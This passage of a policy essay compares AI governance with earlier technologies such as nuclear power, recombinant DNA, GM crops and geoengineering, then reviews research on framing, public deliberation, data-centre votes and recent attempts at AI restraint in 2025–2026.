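| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Some of these entries are debatable. Vermeer describes genetic engineering as it was in the 1970s and treats biological weapons separately, which explains the surprising "No" under dual use. The entry for the internet reflects its early years, before attacks on power grids and hospitals became a concern.

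Vermeer then matches possible kinds of AI to the four histories. If AI is dangerous, expensive to develop and dependent on physical assets, nuclear governance is a useful model. If it poses little risk, governments could leave most decisions to technical communities, as they did with the internet. If it is dangerous but cheap to develop, genetic engineering is the better guide.

AI in 2026 fits more than one of these descriptions. Training a leading model, like developing nuclear technology, takes enormous resources, in this case computing power, but anyone with a copy of an open model can modify it cheaply. Monitoring large data centres might therefore work for training but do almost nothing about modification.

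The nuclear record is more encouraging than many people expected. President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only ten have ever acquired them, and one of those, South Africa, gave them up.

Vermeer compares AI with encryption, which scrambles information so that only the intended recipient can read it. The US government classed strong encryption products as munitions and restricted their export until the late 1990s. Determined foreign users obtained them anyway, and American companies lost sales. Manufacturers also built deliberately weak versions for export, which left security flaws that researchers were still discovering in 2023. Vermeer therefore warns policymakers against relying on similar controls over software or model weights.

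That warning is sound about enforcement, but the consequences of failure differ. Encryption mostly protects the person using it. If a leaked AI model could help someone make a pathogen, even a year's delay might justify a good deal of lost trade.

Vermeer chose these four technologies partly because influential people had already proposed them as models for AI. Issues in Science and Technology adds a less famous one, the polygraph, or lie detector. An American court refused to accept its results as evidence in the 1920s, and scientists repeatedly questioned its reliability. Employers still used it, and by 1983 they and others outside the federal government were giving more than a million tests a year. A rule that covers one setting can let an unreliable technology spread in others, and facial recognition has spread in much the same way.

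### Asilomar and its successors

People who want scientists to regulate themselves often cite a February 1975 meeting at Asilomar in California on recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. Biologists worried that an altered microbe might cause cancer or resist antibiotics. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford University had called for a voluntary halt to certain experiments, and researchers around the world complied. Geoengineering researchers deliberately modeled a 2010 meeting of their own on the one at Asilomar.

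About 140 people attended the meeting, including a Soviet delegation. Most were life scientists, but lawyers, journalists and officials also came. They agreed that most of the research could resume if laboratories took precautions that matched the risk, while the most dangerous experiments stayed on hold. In June 1976 their recommendations became the basis of guidelines for researchers funded by the US National Institutes of Health.

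Vermeer counts this as successful governance under uncertainty. Stilgoe (2023) objects that the researchers who set the agenda were the same people the rules would govern. Senator Ted Kennedy complained at the time that "they were making public policy. And they were making it in private." Others suspected that the scientists mainly wanted to head off legislation.

Both assessments can be right, because the narrow agenda was probably one reason for the success. A small group of specialists could agree on how to contain a microbe, but they would have found it much harder to agree on whether anyone should alter living things or who should profit from it.

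On the evening the federal guidelines came out, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, held a public hearing on the research. A local review board then met twice a week through the autumn of 1976, and scientists had to explain their plans to people outside the field. In February 1977 the city adopted rules stricter than the federal ones, including regular laboratory inspections.

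Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry. Issues in Science and Technology credits public participation with building the trust that made this possible. The city's universities would probably have attracted biotechnology companies anyway, so the example is better evidence that local oversight need not drive research away than that public participation helped the industry grow.

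Later attempts to repeat Asilomar have gone less well. After the gene-editing tool CRISPR appeared in 2012, scientists called for restraint in altering human embryos. Peterson and Nicholson (2026) recall in *First Comes the Science* that a 2015 international summit asked for broad agreement in society, as well as proof of safety, before anyone used the method to create a pregnancy. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from edited embryos. Other researchers had known about his work and not stopped it. By then the field was larger than at the time of Asilomar in 1975 and had more money at stake, and the dispute was about ethics as well as safety.

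Conditions in AI are even further from those of 1975. A 2017 meeting at Asilomar produced principles for AI. Stilgoe calls them weak and speculative and thinks they did little to shape the technology. In 2023 an open letter asked developers to pause large AI experiments, but Vermeer reports that developers promptly ignored it, including many who had signed it. The letter asked competing companies to stop their main line of work while experts still disagreed about the danger, whereas Berg's group in 1974 had asked a few laboratories to postpone specific experiments whose dangers the researchers already accepted.

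### Genetically modified crops and nanotechnology

European consumers had little say over genetically modified (GM) crops before the crops reached them. In 1996 American exporters began shipping GM soya to Europe mixed with ordinary soya, so shoppers could not tell which foods contained it. Opposition grew, and the European Union approved no new GM crops between 1998 and 2004. A World Trade Organization panel later ruled that the delay had broken trade rules. The British government held a national public debate on GM crops in 2003, long after the main products had arrived.

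Many people concluded that developers should consult the public early, and DSG's *Governance and Policy Resources* cites GM organisms as a source of lessons about public engagement for solar geoengineering. But late consultation was only one problem. In the same year as the first soya shipments, the British government admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably spread to people, which badly damaged trust in food regulators. The soya also offered shoppers no obvious benefit. A GM tomato purée that British supermarkets labelled clearly and sold cheaply did well at first.

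Someone who chooses to use a chatbot is like the shopper who bought the labelled purée, and can stop whenever it disappoints. Someone whose bank or employer uses AI to make decisions about them is closer to the shopper with the unlabelled soya. Public trust in AI that people choose to use is therefore a poor guide to how they will react to AI that others use on them.

Funders of nanotechnology (engineering materials at the scale of billionths of a metre) wanted to avoid another dispute like the one over GM crops. In 2004 the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering recommended public discussion while the field was still young. A UK research council later consulted members of the public about medical uses before deciding what to fund, and no comparable dispute followed.

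Nanotechnology might have escaped controversy even without the early engagement, because the word covers everything from sunscreen to computer components, so opponents never had one obvious product to reject. For AI in general, it is too late to fully copy early engagement, since the products are already in use. It could still help with applications that are still being planned.

Ulnicane, Eke and colleagues (2021), in *Good governance as a response to discontents?*, looked for lessons across many emerging technologies. They examined 49 AI policy documents published in Europe and the United States from 2016 to 2018, then turned to research on how other technologies had been governed. They recommend six things:

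- Include civil society in decisions, and prevent well-funded interests from dominating.
- Use the state to reduce harm and mediate between interests, as well as to correct markets.
- Aim for social benefits rather than economic growth alone.
- Cooperate across borders instead of treating AI as a race.
- Draw on decades of work in computing ethics, and rely less on medical ethics.
- Apply responsible innovation, as funders have done with nanotechnology and geoengineering.

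The advice about medical ethics is the least familiar. Medical researchers can usually assume that curing disease is a good aim, so their ethics rules focus on protecting patients. But nobody can assume that every new AI capability is desirable. Critics of SPICE, a solar geoengineering project, likewise objected to its purpose.

Ulnicane and colleagues also noticed that the policy documents often warned against regulating too early or too much but hardly ever applied such caution to voluntary ethics codes. However, their six lessons come from scholars' recommendations, not from a comparison of technologies governed according to that advice with others that were not. The lessons are therefore good things to try, but they are weak evidence that any of them works.

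### Geoengineering scholars look to AI

The comparison also began to run the other way in 2026, when Peterson and Nicholson introduced a series on what gene editing, carbon removal and AI could teach people who work on solar geoengineering (*When Governance Lags*, 2026). They expect AI to be most informative about security and restraint, and about what happens when several disruptive technologies develop at once. They describe such comparisons as "orientation rather than prediction".

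In June 2026 DSG and another organisation brought together nearly 20 specialists in AI, public health, energy and climate intervention. *Readiness Is Not a Destination* (Peterson, 2026) reports that one participant asked who benefits if governance stays weak. Some companies and governments may prefer weak governance and work to maintain it, which challenges the usual account that rules simply lag behind technology.

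Participants also warned against preparing for the wrong danger, recalling how American households bought duct tape and plastic sheeting after the attacks of 11 September 2001. One remarked that the field had not settled whether solar geoengineering was the pandemic or the vaccine. People who see it as the pandemic will look for precedents in weapons control, while those who see it as the vaccine will look to medicine. In such cases, people's choice of analogy may only express an opinion they already held.

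AI specialists seem to borrow less from climate policy. The online essay *What AI Governance Can Learn from Climate* criticizes how rarely the two communities talk to each other. A reader who works on climate replied that many of the parallels were true but offered few lessons anyone could act on.

### When an analogy supports a policy

Many historical comparisons are open to the objection that two technologies can both be powerful, risky and international without the same policy working for both. An analogy is evidence for or against a policy only if the new case shares whatever made the policy succeed or fail in the old one, and no other difference would change the outcome.

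The comparison between geoengineering companies and drug companies largely passes this test. Legal Planet's *Should Private Firms Be Involved in Cooling the Planet* (2025) explains that drug companies have enormous financial incentives to get favourable results, so governments regulate clinical trials tightly. A company selling reflective particles would have the same incentive, and so does an AI company that tests its own models. This incentive is a good reason to have someone independent check the results in all three cases.

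The analogy is limited because researchers cannot check all three technologies in the same way. A drug trial compares patients who take the medicine with similar patients who do not. Aerosol injection allows no such comparison. AI falls in between, because researchers can compare people who use a system with people who don't, but they cannot compare a world that has advanced AI with one that never built it.

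The analogy with nuclear technology only partly supports the idea of an IAEA for AI. Nuclear inspections work because a bomb requires scarce material that is hard to make and possible to detect. Training the largest models is similarly limited by access to chips and data centres, so the analogy supports monitoring those, but not trying to track every copy of a published model.

A few decision-makers in either geoengineering or AI could impose risks on everyone else, which supports giving outsiders a say in both. A non-use agreement for geoengineering would be comparatively easy to keep because hardly anyone profits from it yet, but that isn't true of AI. An AI moratorium modelled on the non-use proposal would therefore need a way to deal with companies that stand to lose money.

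History also provides very few cases, and nobody can rerun them. Makrehchi observes that societies eventually absorbed every earlier disruption, from the printing press to nuclear weapons, by developing new institutions. This record offers limited reassurance, because people can look back only on disasters that someone survived. The world also came close to nuclear war in 1962, and a different outcome would have changed the lesson people draw from nuclear weapons.

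Hatz accepts that AI and nuclear technology differ greatly but argues that comparing them can still be useful. Nuclear strategy provides concepts that can be adapted to AI. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the theory of mutual deterrence to a world in which each great power could sabotage the others' AI projects, and trying to apply the theory shows where it no longer fits. Failures of nuclear policy provide warnings, and it is also useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI. Bold proposals such as the Baruch Plan also widen the range of policies people are willing to discuss.

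This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but the test is still needed. Even a warning depends on a shared cause, so the failure of the Baruch Plan is relevant to AI only if a rival would reject an AI agreement for the same reason, that it would preserve someone else's lead. Using history to widen the range of ideas requires the least similarity, since the Baruch Plan shows only that a government once formally proposed giving up control of its most powerful technology. Whether a government would do so with AI depends on what it thinks its rivals are building.

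## Framing, public participation and restraint in advanced AI

What a government believes about its rivals' AI projects depends partly on how people describe AI. Four frames dominate that argument.

| Frame | Who uses it | What it favours | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| National race | The White House, some senators and AI companies | Light rules and fast development | Dangers that winners and losers would share |
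| Catastrophic risk | Some AI scientists, campaigners and company leaders | Pauses, bans and international limits | Harm that AI already does |
| Present harms | Many researchers who study bias, misinformation and work | Rules for particular uses, such as hiring | Dangers from more capable systems |
| Ordinary technology | Some computer scientists, and many people who live near data centres | Familiar kinds of regulation | The possibility that AI is unlike earlier technologies |

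The race frame is prominent in Washington. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) traces how politicians use it to argue against regulation. Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". In May 2026 President Trump called off the signing of an AI order because he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", according to *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026). He signed a revised order less than two weeks later, as O'Brien (2026) reports in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*. The revised order created a voluntary scheme that gives the government access to the most capable models 30 days in advance.

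Some people who talk about an AI race are sincerely worried about China, and others want contracts or looser rules. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," the policy researcher Samm Sacks says in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In *Notes from the other existential risk*, a writer who has long worked on climate change recalls that campaigners once dismissed China as a wrecker of climate talks. China now makes over 80% of the world's solar panels, though it is still the largest emitter. The example shows that a country's position can change, though not that China would keep an AI agreement.

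The best-known statement of the catastrophic-risk frame came in May 2023, when leading AI scientists and chief executives said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Critics who emphasise present harms reply that such warnings are speculative and serve AI companies' interests. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, reject both the race frame and the prospect of imminent superintelligence in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly. Rapid progress in model capabilities does not refute their argument, which is mainly about adoption.

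### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the critics' claim in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in a single newspaper's style, so that the texts would differ in topic but not in style.

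The headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a 5-point scale. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

| Rating of immediate harms | Change in the first experiment to measure it | Change in the third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 (p < 0.01) | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
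| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | +0.36 (p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |
| Impact if they occur (1–10) | −0.42 (p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |

These p-values include a correction for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, and without it about three would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect. The one result that suggests distraction, the fall of 0.42, narrowly missed significance and did not recur. In every group, people thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

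The experiments are good evidence that a few headlines do not make readers forget about bias or job losses. But readers can worry more about everything at once, while parliamentary committees have limited time and research funders have limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly points out that the experiments leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention. Surveys about moral hazard in geoengineering have the same weakness.

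Some critics argue that talk of extinction makes AI sound powerful, which attracts investment and draws attention away from current harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also questions the institutional version of this argument. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the fear. Researchers would need to follow budgets and legislation over time to choose between these explanations.

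### Which descriptions change minds

Word choice seems to matter less than the information conveyed. For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave Americans seven or eight pages to read about chatbots or recommendation systems. Some read a version in which models "think" and "make decisions", while others read the same facts without such human language. A separate group read articles about AI's catastrophic dangers. The analysis covered 815 people.

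Hou and colleagues reported Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of 10 in favour of an effect means that the data are ten times as probable if the text has an effect as if it has none. Unlike a p-value, a Bayes factor can also provide evidence that there is no effect. For 12 of the 13 outcomes, the data favoured no difference between human and neutral language. But after reading about the dangers, people thought worse of AI's effect on society (a Bayes factor of about 147,000) and had less faith in safety testing (about 37). Evidence that they worried more about losing control of AI was inconclusive.

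The part of the study about danger is weaker than these factors suggest. It had only 97 participants, and Hou and colleagues compared their answers before and after reading, not with those of a control group. Some participants may have guessed what the researchers expected. Still, the pattern resembles the one for solar geoengineering, where a comparison with volcanoes made little difference but a warning of famine lowered support.

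Favourable messages may work better for AI than for geoengineering. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) report a preregistered experiment with 2,142 Americans. People who read that AI could help the environment became more optimistic about AI, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies. In the comparable geoengineering experiment, a favourable text reduced anxiety but not opposition.

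Fewer experiments have tested the race frame. In GovAI's 2019 study *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, most messages about an arms race hardly changed Americans' preferences. Only one had a clear effect, a 27% drop in agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI.

Poll results about the AI race depend heavily on whether the question includes a tradeoff. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 US adults, and only 22% said it was not too important or not at all important for their country to lead the world in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes that public opinion broadly fits the White House's description of a race. But most voters in Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* chose stricter rules even if China might take the lead. These results are compatible,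 because someone can want their country to lead in AI and still care more about stricter rules. A politician who quotes only the first kind of poll leaves out what people choose when those goals conflict.

Campaigners have also compared frames directly. In October 2025, for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages and asked which would be most and least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition. The 18 messages covered six themes, with only three messages each. Jobs and children scored highest and existential risk lowest. This method ranks the messages without measuring how well any of them works, so existential risk could come last and still persuade many people. The small number of messages per theme also meant that a single poor one, about an AI therapist, lowered the score for mental health.

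The ranking fits other evidence. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025 and found that 64% feared job losses. *Notes from the other existential risk* reports that only 27% in the same survey feared that AI would go rogue. Yet in a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026). Opinion may have shifted between the surveys, but the questions also differed. Many people will say they are concerned about extinction when a pollster raises it, even if it isn't what worries them most.

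### A new official name

On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) quotes the instruction that the executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old term. Politico described the order as an effort to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development", according to Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026).

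Trump ordered US agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". AI researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field. The order kept the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people, so an email filter now counts as Super Intelligence. Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a new legal definition, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*.

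The main drawback is confusion for people who want to prohibit superintelligence in the original sense. In early December, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. A voter who has learned the official meaning might think Sanders wants to ban email filters. The word "geoengineering" caused similar confusion because it covered two very different kinds of method.

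Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that federal officials have mostly complied with the order. But some leading agencies still use both terms, and one State Department page uses "Super Intelligence" near the top and then "AI" four times below. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Nobody has published an experiment on whether the new name changes opinion. The results on human language suggest that reading the name once would have a small effect at most, but people may hear an official name for years.

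### The danger of putting a date on a warning

Climate campaigners spent years treating 1.5 °C of warming as a limit. *Notes from the other existential risk* argues that many people came to imagine it as a cliff edge, although scientists had described many separate thresholds. When a single year passed 1.5 °C, campaigners had to explain that they had not already lost. The writer sees the same risk in arguments about exactly when human-level AI will arrive.

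*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, has a year in its title. A year without a disaster is only weak evidence against a danger that could come at any time, but opponents will probably treat the warning as false if 2027 passes quietly. Someone who puts the chance of a disaster at 10% a year should expect five years without one 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Neither a disaster in the first year nor five years without one would show whether that estimate was right.

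Campaigners need to give some sense of timing, because a government will not prepare for something that might be centuries away. They could tie their warnings to observable events instead of dates. For example, "before companies let AI systems run their research without supervision" is a better deadline than a particular year, because it shifts with the pace of AI progress.

### Deliberative exercises and what came of them

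AI companies have paid for public deliberation much more readily than geoengineering companies have. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help choose rules for a chatbot. Participants could vote on existing rules or add their own (*Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) describe training an experimental model on the results. Anthropic later said it had added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for its Claude 3 models. This change was small, but few deliberative exercises on any technology have led to an identifiable change.

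| Exercise | Who took part | What they discussed | Who organised it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Rules for a chatbot | Anthropic and a non-profit |
| Deliberative Poll, October 2025 | 202 people across the United States and 52 from Colorado | Proposals in Colorado's AI law | Stanford University |
| Industry-Wide Forum, November 2025 | 503 people in India and the United States | How people should use AI agents | Stanford, Meta and other companies |
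| Swiss citizens' assembly, November 2025 | 40 people | AI in society, leading to 20 proposals | EPFL, a Swiss university, and partners |

The Colorado exercise came closest to a legal decision. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that participants considered rules for algorithms that make decisions about people, and that the organisers compared them with control groups. This comparison shows whether deliberation changed participants' opinions or whether everyone's opinions were changing anyway, which the geoengineering workshops could not show. But Colorado had already passed the law, and the participants could not amend it.

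Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* lists Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal among the industry forum's partners. The forum asked how people should use AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, and where users see most value in them. Those questions assume that people will use agents. Someone who did not want companies to build them could say so, but would be answering a different question. Similarly, people in the geoengineering focus groups had little chance to propose a ban. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* acknowledges the larger difficulty that companies are already deploying agents and so making many of the decisions in practice.

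Governments could give such exercises more weight by agreeing in advance to respond to them. The Swiss assembly proposed labels for human-made work and support for people changing careers, but a university rather than a government had organised it. In June 2026 an Irish parliamentary committee recommended a national citizens' assembly on AI, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Irish governments have held referendums after earlier assemblies, so an assembly on AI could have more influence than any exercise a company runs.

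Google DeepMind is exploring whether AI could represent people in discussions of AI policy. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) presents AI agents that interview a person and then argue for that person's views. In early trials with simulated people, the agents quickly agreed on general policy statements, which didn't force them to choose between priorities. The Oxford Principles for geoengineering won wide support for a similar reason. To make the agents disagree, the researchers had them divide a budget among four priorities.

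The researchers measured influence by how close the final budget came to the one each simulated person wanted. Suppose Maria wants to divide the money 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group settles on 25 for each. The gaps of 15, 5, 5 and 15 add up to 40, and subtracting half of that from 100 gives a similarity of 80. In nearly 6,000 simulated discussions, agents had more influence when they wrote longer messages, cooperated less or spoke later. Influence also depended on the underlying AI model, so a person with a better agent might get more of what they wanted.

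When 746 people tried the system, most preferred taking part themselves, but they liked the agents better than having one AI model interview them and write the policy alone. The agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between that method and taking part directly. However, "taking part directly" meant one human discussing a budget with four AI agents, so the study does not show how people would compare an agent with a discussion with their neighbours.

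### What voters did without an invitation

The most consequential public participation in AI during 2026 was probably a series of local votes on data centres. On 3 November, US voters in 10 states decided 41 data-centre ballot measures, by CNBC's count, and sided against data centres in nearly all of them (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, November 2026). *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Capital B, November 2026) reports that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents talked about electricity bills, water and air pollution, the same concerns they might have raised about a factory.

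These voters had no briefing packs or trained facilitators, but unlike participants in the industry forum, many of them could stop something. The outcomes also match wider opinion. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 49% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area and 21% supported them.

The votes complicate an explanation that fitted the geoengineering experiments, which was that opponents can stop a project only if it depends on an institution obliged to listen to them. AI companies do not answer to voters in small towns, but they need land, electricity and permits, which gives those voters some power over them. They also need a very large building to train a leading AI model, whereas Stardust can develop particles in a laboratory that nobody nearby notices.

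Local power over AI has limits. A company that loses a vote can build in another town or country, and the people who live near a data centre are only a few of those its models will affect. Rejecting a data centre because of its water use also doesn't settle what the models inside it should be allowed to do.

The votes may also reflect wider concern about AI, not only local complaints. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) found that 64% of adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while only 8% thought development was too slow. Our World in Data compared five surveys, and in each one more Americans were negative than positive about AI. People who want slower development have few chances to vote on it, so some may have used the data-centre measures to express that view, though the vote totals alone cannot show how many.

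Deliberation does not always make people's views more moderate. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people at a Harvard talk and two-sided conversation about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Of the newcomers to the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. The audience had chosen to attend an event about a book with a clear thesis, so the results are weak evidence about the general public. They do suggest that whoever introduces people to the subject has considerable influence over their views.

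### Four attempts at restraint

Recent attempts to slow or control AI differ in who can enforce them and who had a say.

| Attempt | Who can enforce it | Who shaped it |
|---|---|---|
| Call to prohibit superintelligence, October 2025 | Nobody, unless governments adopt it | The organisers, followed by anyone who chose to sign |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | The White House, by political pressure | The administration and company executives |
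| Bills in Congress, late 2026 | A new federal regulator, if Congress passes one | Members of Congress |
| Anthropic's training delay, November 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic |

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, organised the 2025 call. Signatories wanted a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support for going ahead. Unlike the non-use proposal for solar geoengineering, the call set conditions for lifting the ban. The second condition gives the public a veto, but the signatories did not specify how to measure public support, and a poll, a referendum and a citizens' assembly could produce different results.

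Trump and technology executives agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on the day he renamed AI by executive order. Compton (2026) reports in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that he signed the order after a White House summit with the executives. Trump described the pact as "morally binding", but it is not legally binding. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, so the auditors will start work before they know the standards.

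Outside auditors would still improve on Stardust's code of conduct, which nobody outside the company can check. How much they would improve on it depends on whether they publish their findings and whether a company can dismiss an auditor who criticises it. A company that broke its promise would risk angering the president. That threat could be serious, but it would depend on his priorities at the time.

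Only Congress could give a regulator lasting power over every American developer. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, while the technology changes every few months. Legislators therefore face Collingridge's dilemma, since waiting for clearer evidence will leave them less time to act on it.

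Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment (making a model's behaviour match what people intend). The delay took effect immediately because nobody else had to agree to it. Smaller research projects continued. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

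That is about 5% to 7% of the six weeks. One would expect a small effect when one company delays one stage of its work and its rivals carry on. The estimate comes from a model of AI progress, so it is uncertain, but even if it were five times too low, the delay would gain only 10 to 15 days. The pause could matter more as a precedent, or if Anthropic uses the time to fix a serious weakness. The small effect also shows how much less one developer can achieve alone in AI than in geoengineering, where Harvard's decision to cancel SCoPEx ended the experiment.

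### When rivals might agree to stop

A moratorium would achieve more if the leading countries joined it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead them to join if they came to see losing control of AI as harmful enough. A simple game with invented scores illustrates how this might work. Two countries each decide whether to race towards superintelligence. The winner gains 6 points and the loser loses 4, and if both race, each has an even chance of winning. If either country races, both also lose points for the expected harm of a disaster, 2 if the danger is small and 8 if it is large.

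| What happens | Your score if the danger is small | Your score if the danger is large |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| You race and the other holds back | +4 | −2 |
| You hold back and the other races | −6 | −12 |
| Both race | −1 | −7 |

If the danger is small, a country scores better by racing, whatever the other country does. Both therefore race and end up at −1, although both would be better off if neither raced. If the danger is large, a country does better to hold back as long as the other does too. But if the other races, it does better to race as well, because −7 is better than −12.

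Warnings about catastrophe can therefore make an agreement possible, but they cannot produce one unless each side can check that the other has stopped. Inspecting chips and data centres could help with that. Framing AI development as a race makes agreement harder, because it makes defeat seem worse and the rival less trustworthy.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* describes the growth of official bodies since 2023 as encouraging. These bodies include a network of AI safety institutes that eleven countries and the European Union agreed to form in 2024. The institutes study and test models, which is much easier to accept than giving up a lead. Trump's June 2026 order on AI security still promised to enhance "our global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2026).

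### Can safety work make AI more dangerous?

Some critics of AI companies see a parallel to moral hazard in geoengineering. They worry that safety research gives developers a reason, or an excuse, to build more capable systems sooner. The usual example is training models on human feedback. Researchers concerned about AI safety helped develop the method, and it also made ChatGPT useful enough to sell.

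Whether safety work reduces the total danger depends on how developers respond to it. Suppose each new model has a 2% chance of causing a serious accident, and a company releases two models a year. The chance of at least one accident in a year is about 4%. Safety work that halves the risk from each model cuts this to about 2%. But if the company feels reassured and releases four models a year, the chance returns to about 4%, and if it releases five, the chance rises to about 5%.

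Anthropic's current policy shows the link between safety and speed. Amodei said the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, so better filters will bring those releases forward. Earlier release is not necessarily bad, since the alternative might be to release the same models with worse filters or to leave the market to less careful companies. But the benefit of the filters has to be weighed against the risks of releasing the models earlier.

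Defenders of safety research can argue that it differs from solar geoengineering because giving a model better aims removes some of the danger at its source, while reflecting sunlight leaves the greenhouse gases in the air. This argument is weaker for filters that block dangerous questions, because they leave the model's knowledge in place and anyone who steals the model can run it without them. Such filters are closer to aerosol injection, which also works only while somebody maintains it.

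A second reply is that fear of moral hazard can do harm. *Notes from the other existential risk* describes how climate campaigners long treated adaptation as surrender. In 1992 Al Gore called faith in it "a kind of laziness", though he later changed his mind. Flood defences and heat plans arrived late in many places that needed them. People who refuse to support AI safety research because it might encourage developers could make the same mistake, especially if developers carry on regardless.

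There is little direct evidence on how strongly reassuring safety tests lead companies to release AI models sooner. The experiment by Brodeur and colleagues shows that good news about AI can lower public support for regulation, but the news was about the environment, not safety. Release dates are also set by a few executives rather than by voters, and moral hazard in geoengineering likewise depends on a small group of decision-makers. Researchers could learn more by checking whether companies bring releases forward after reassuring tests and how often they delay them after worrying ones. To avoid the problem, a company could publish its release conditions before testing begins and let an outside body decide whether the model has met them.
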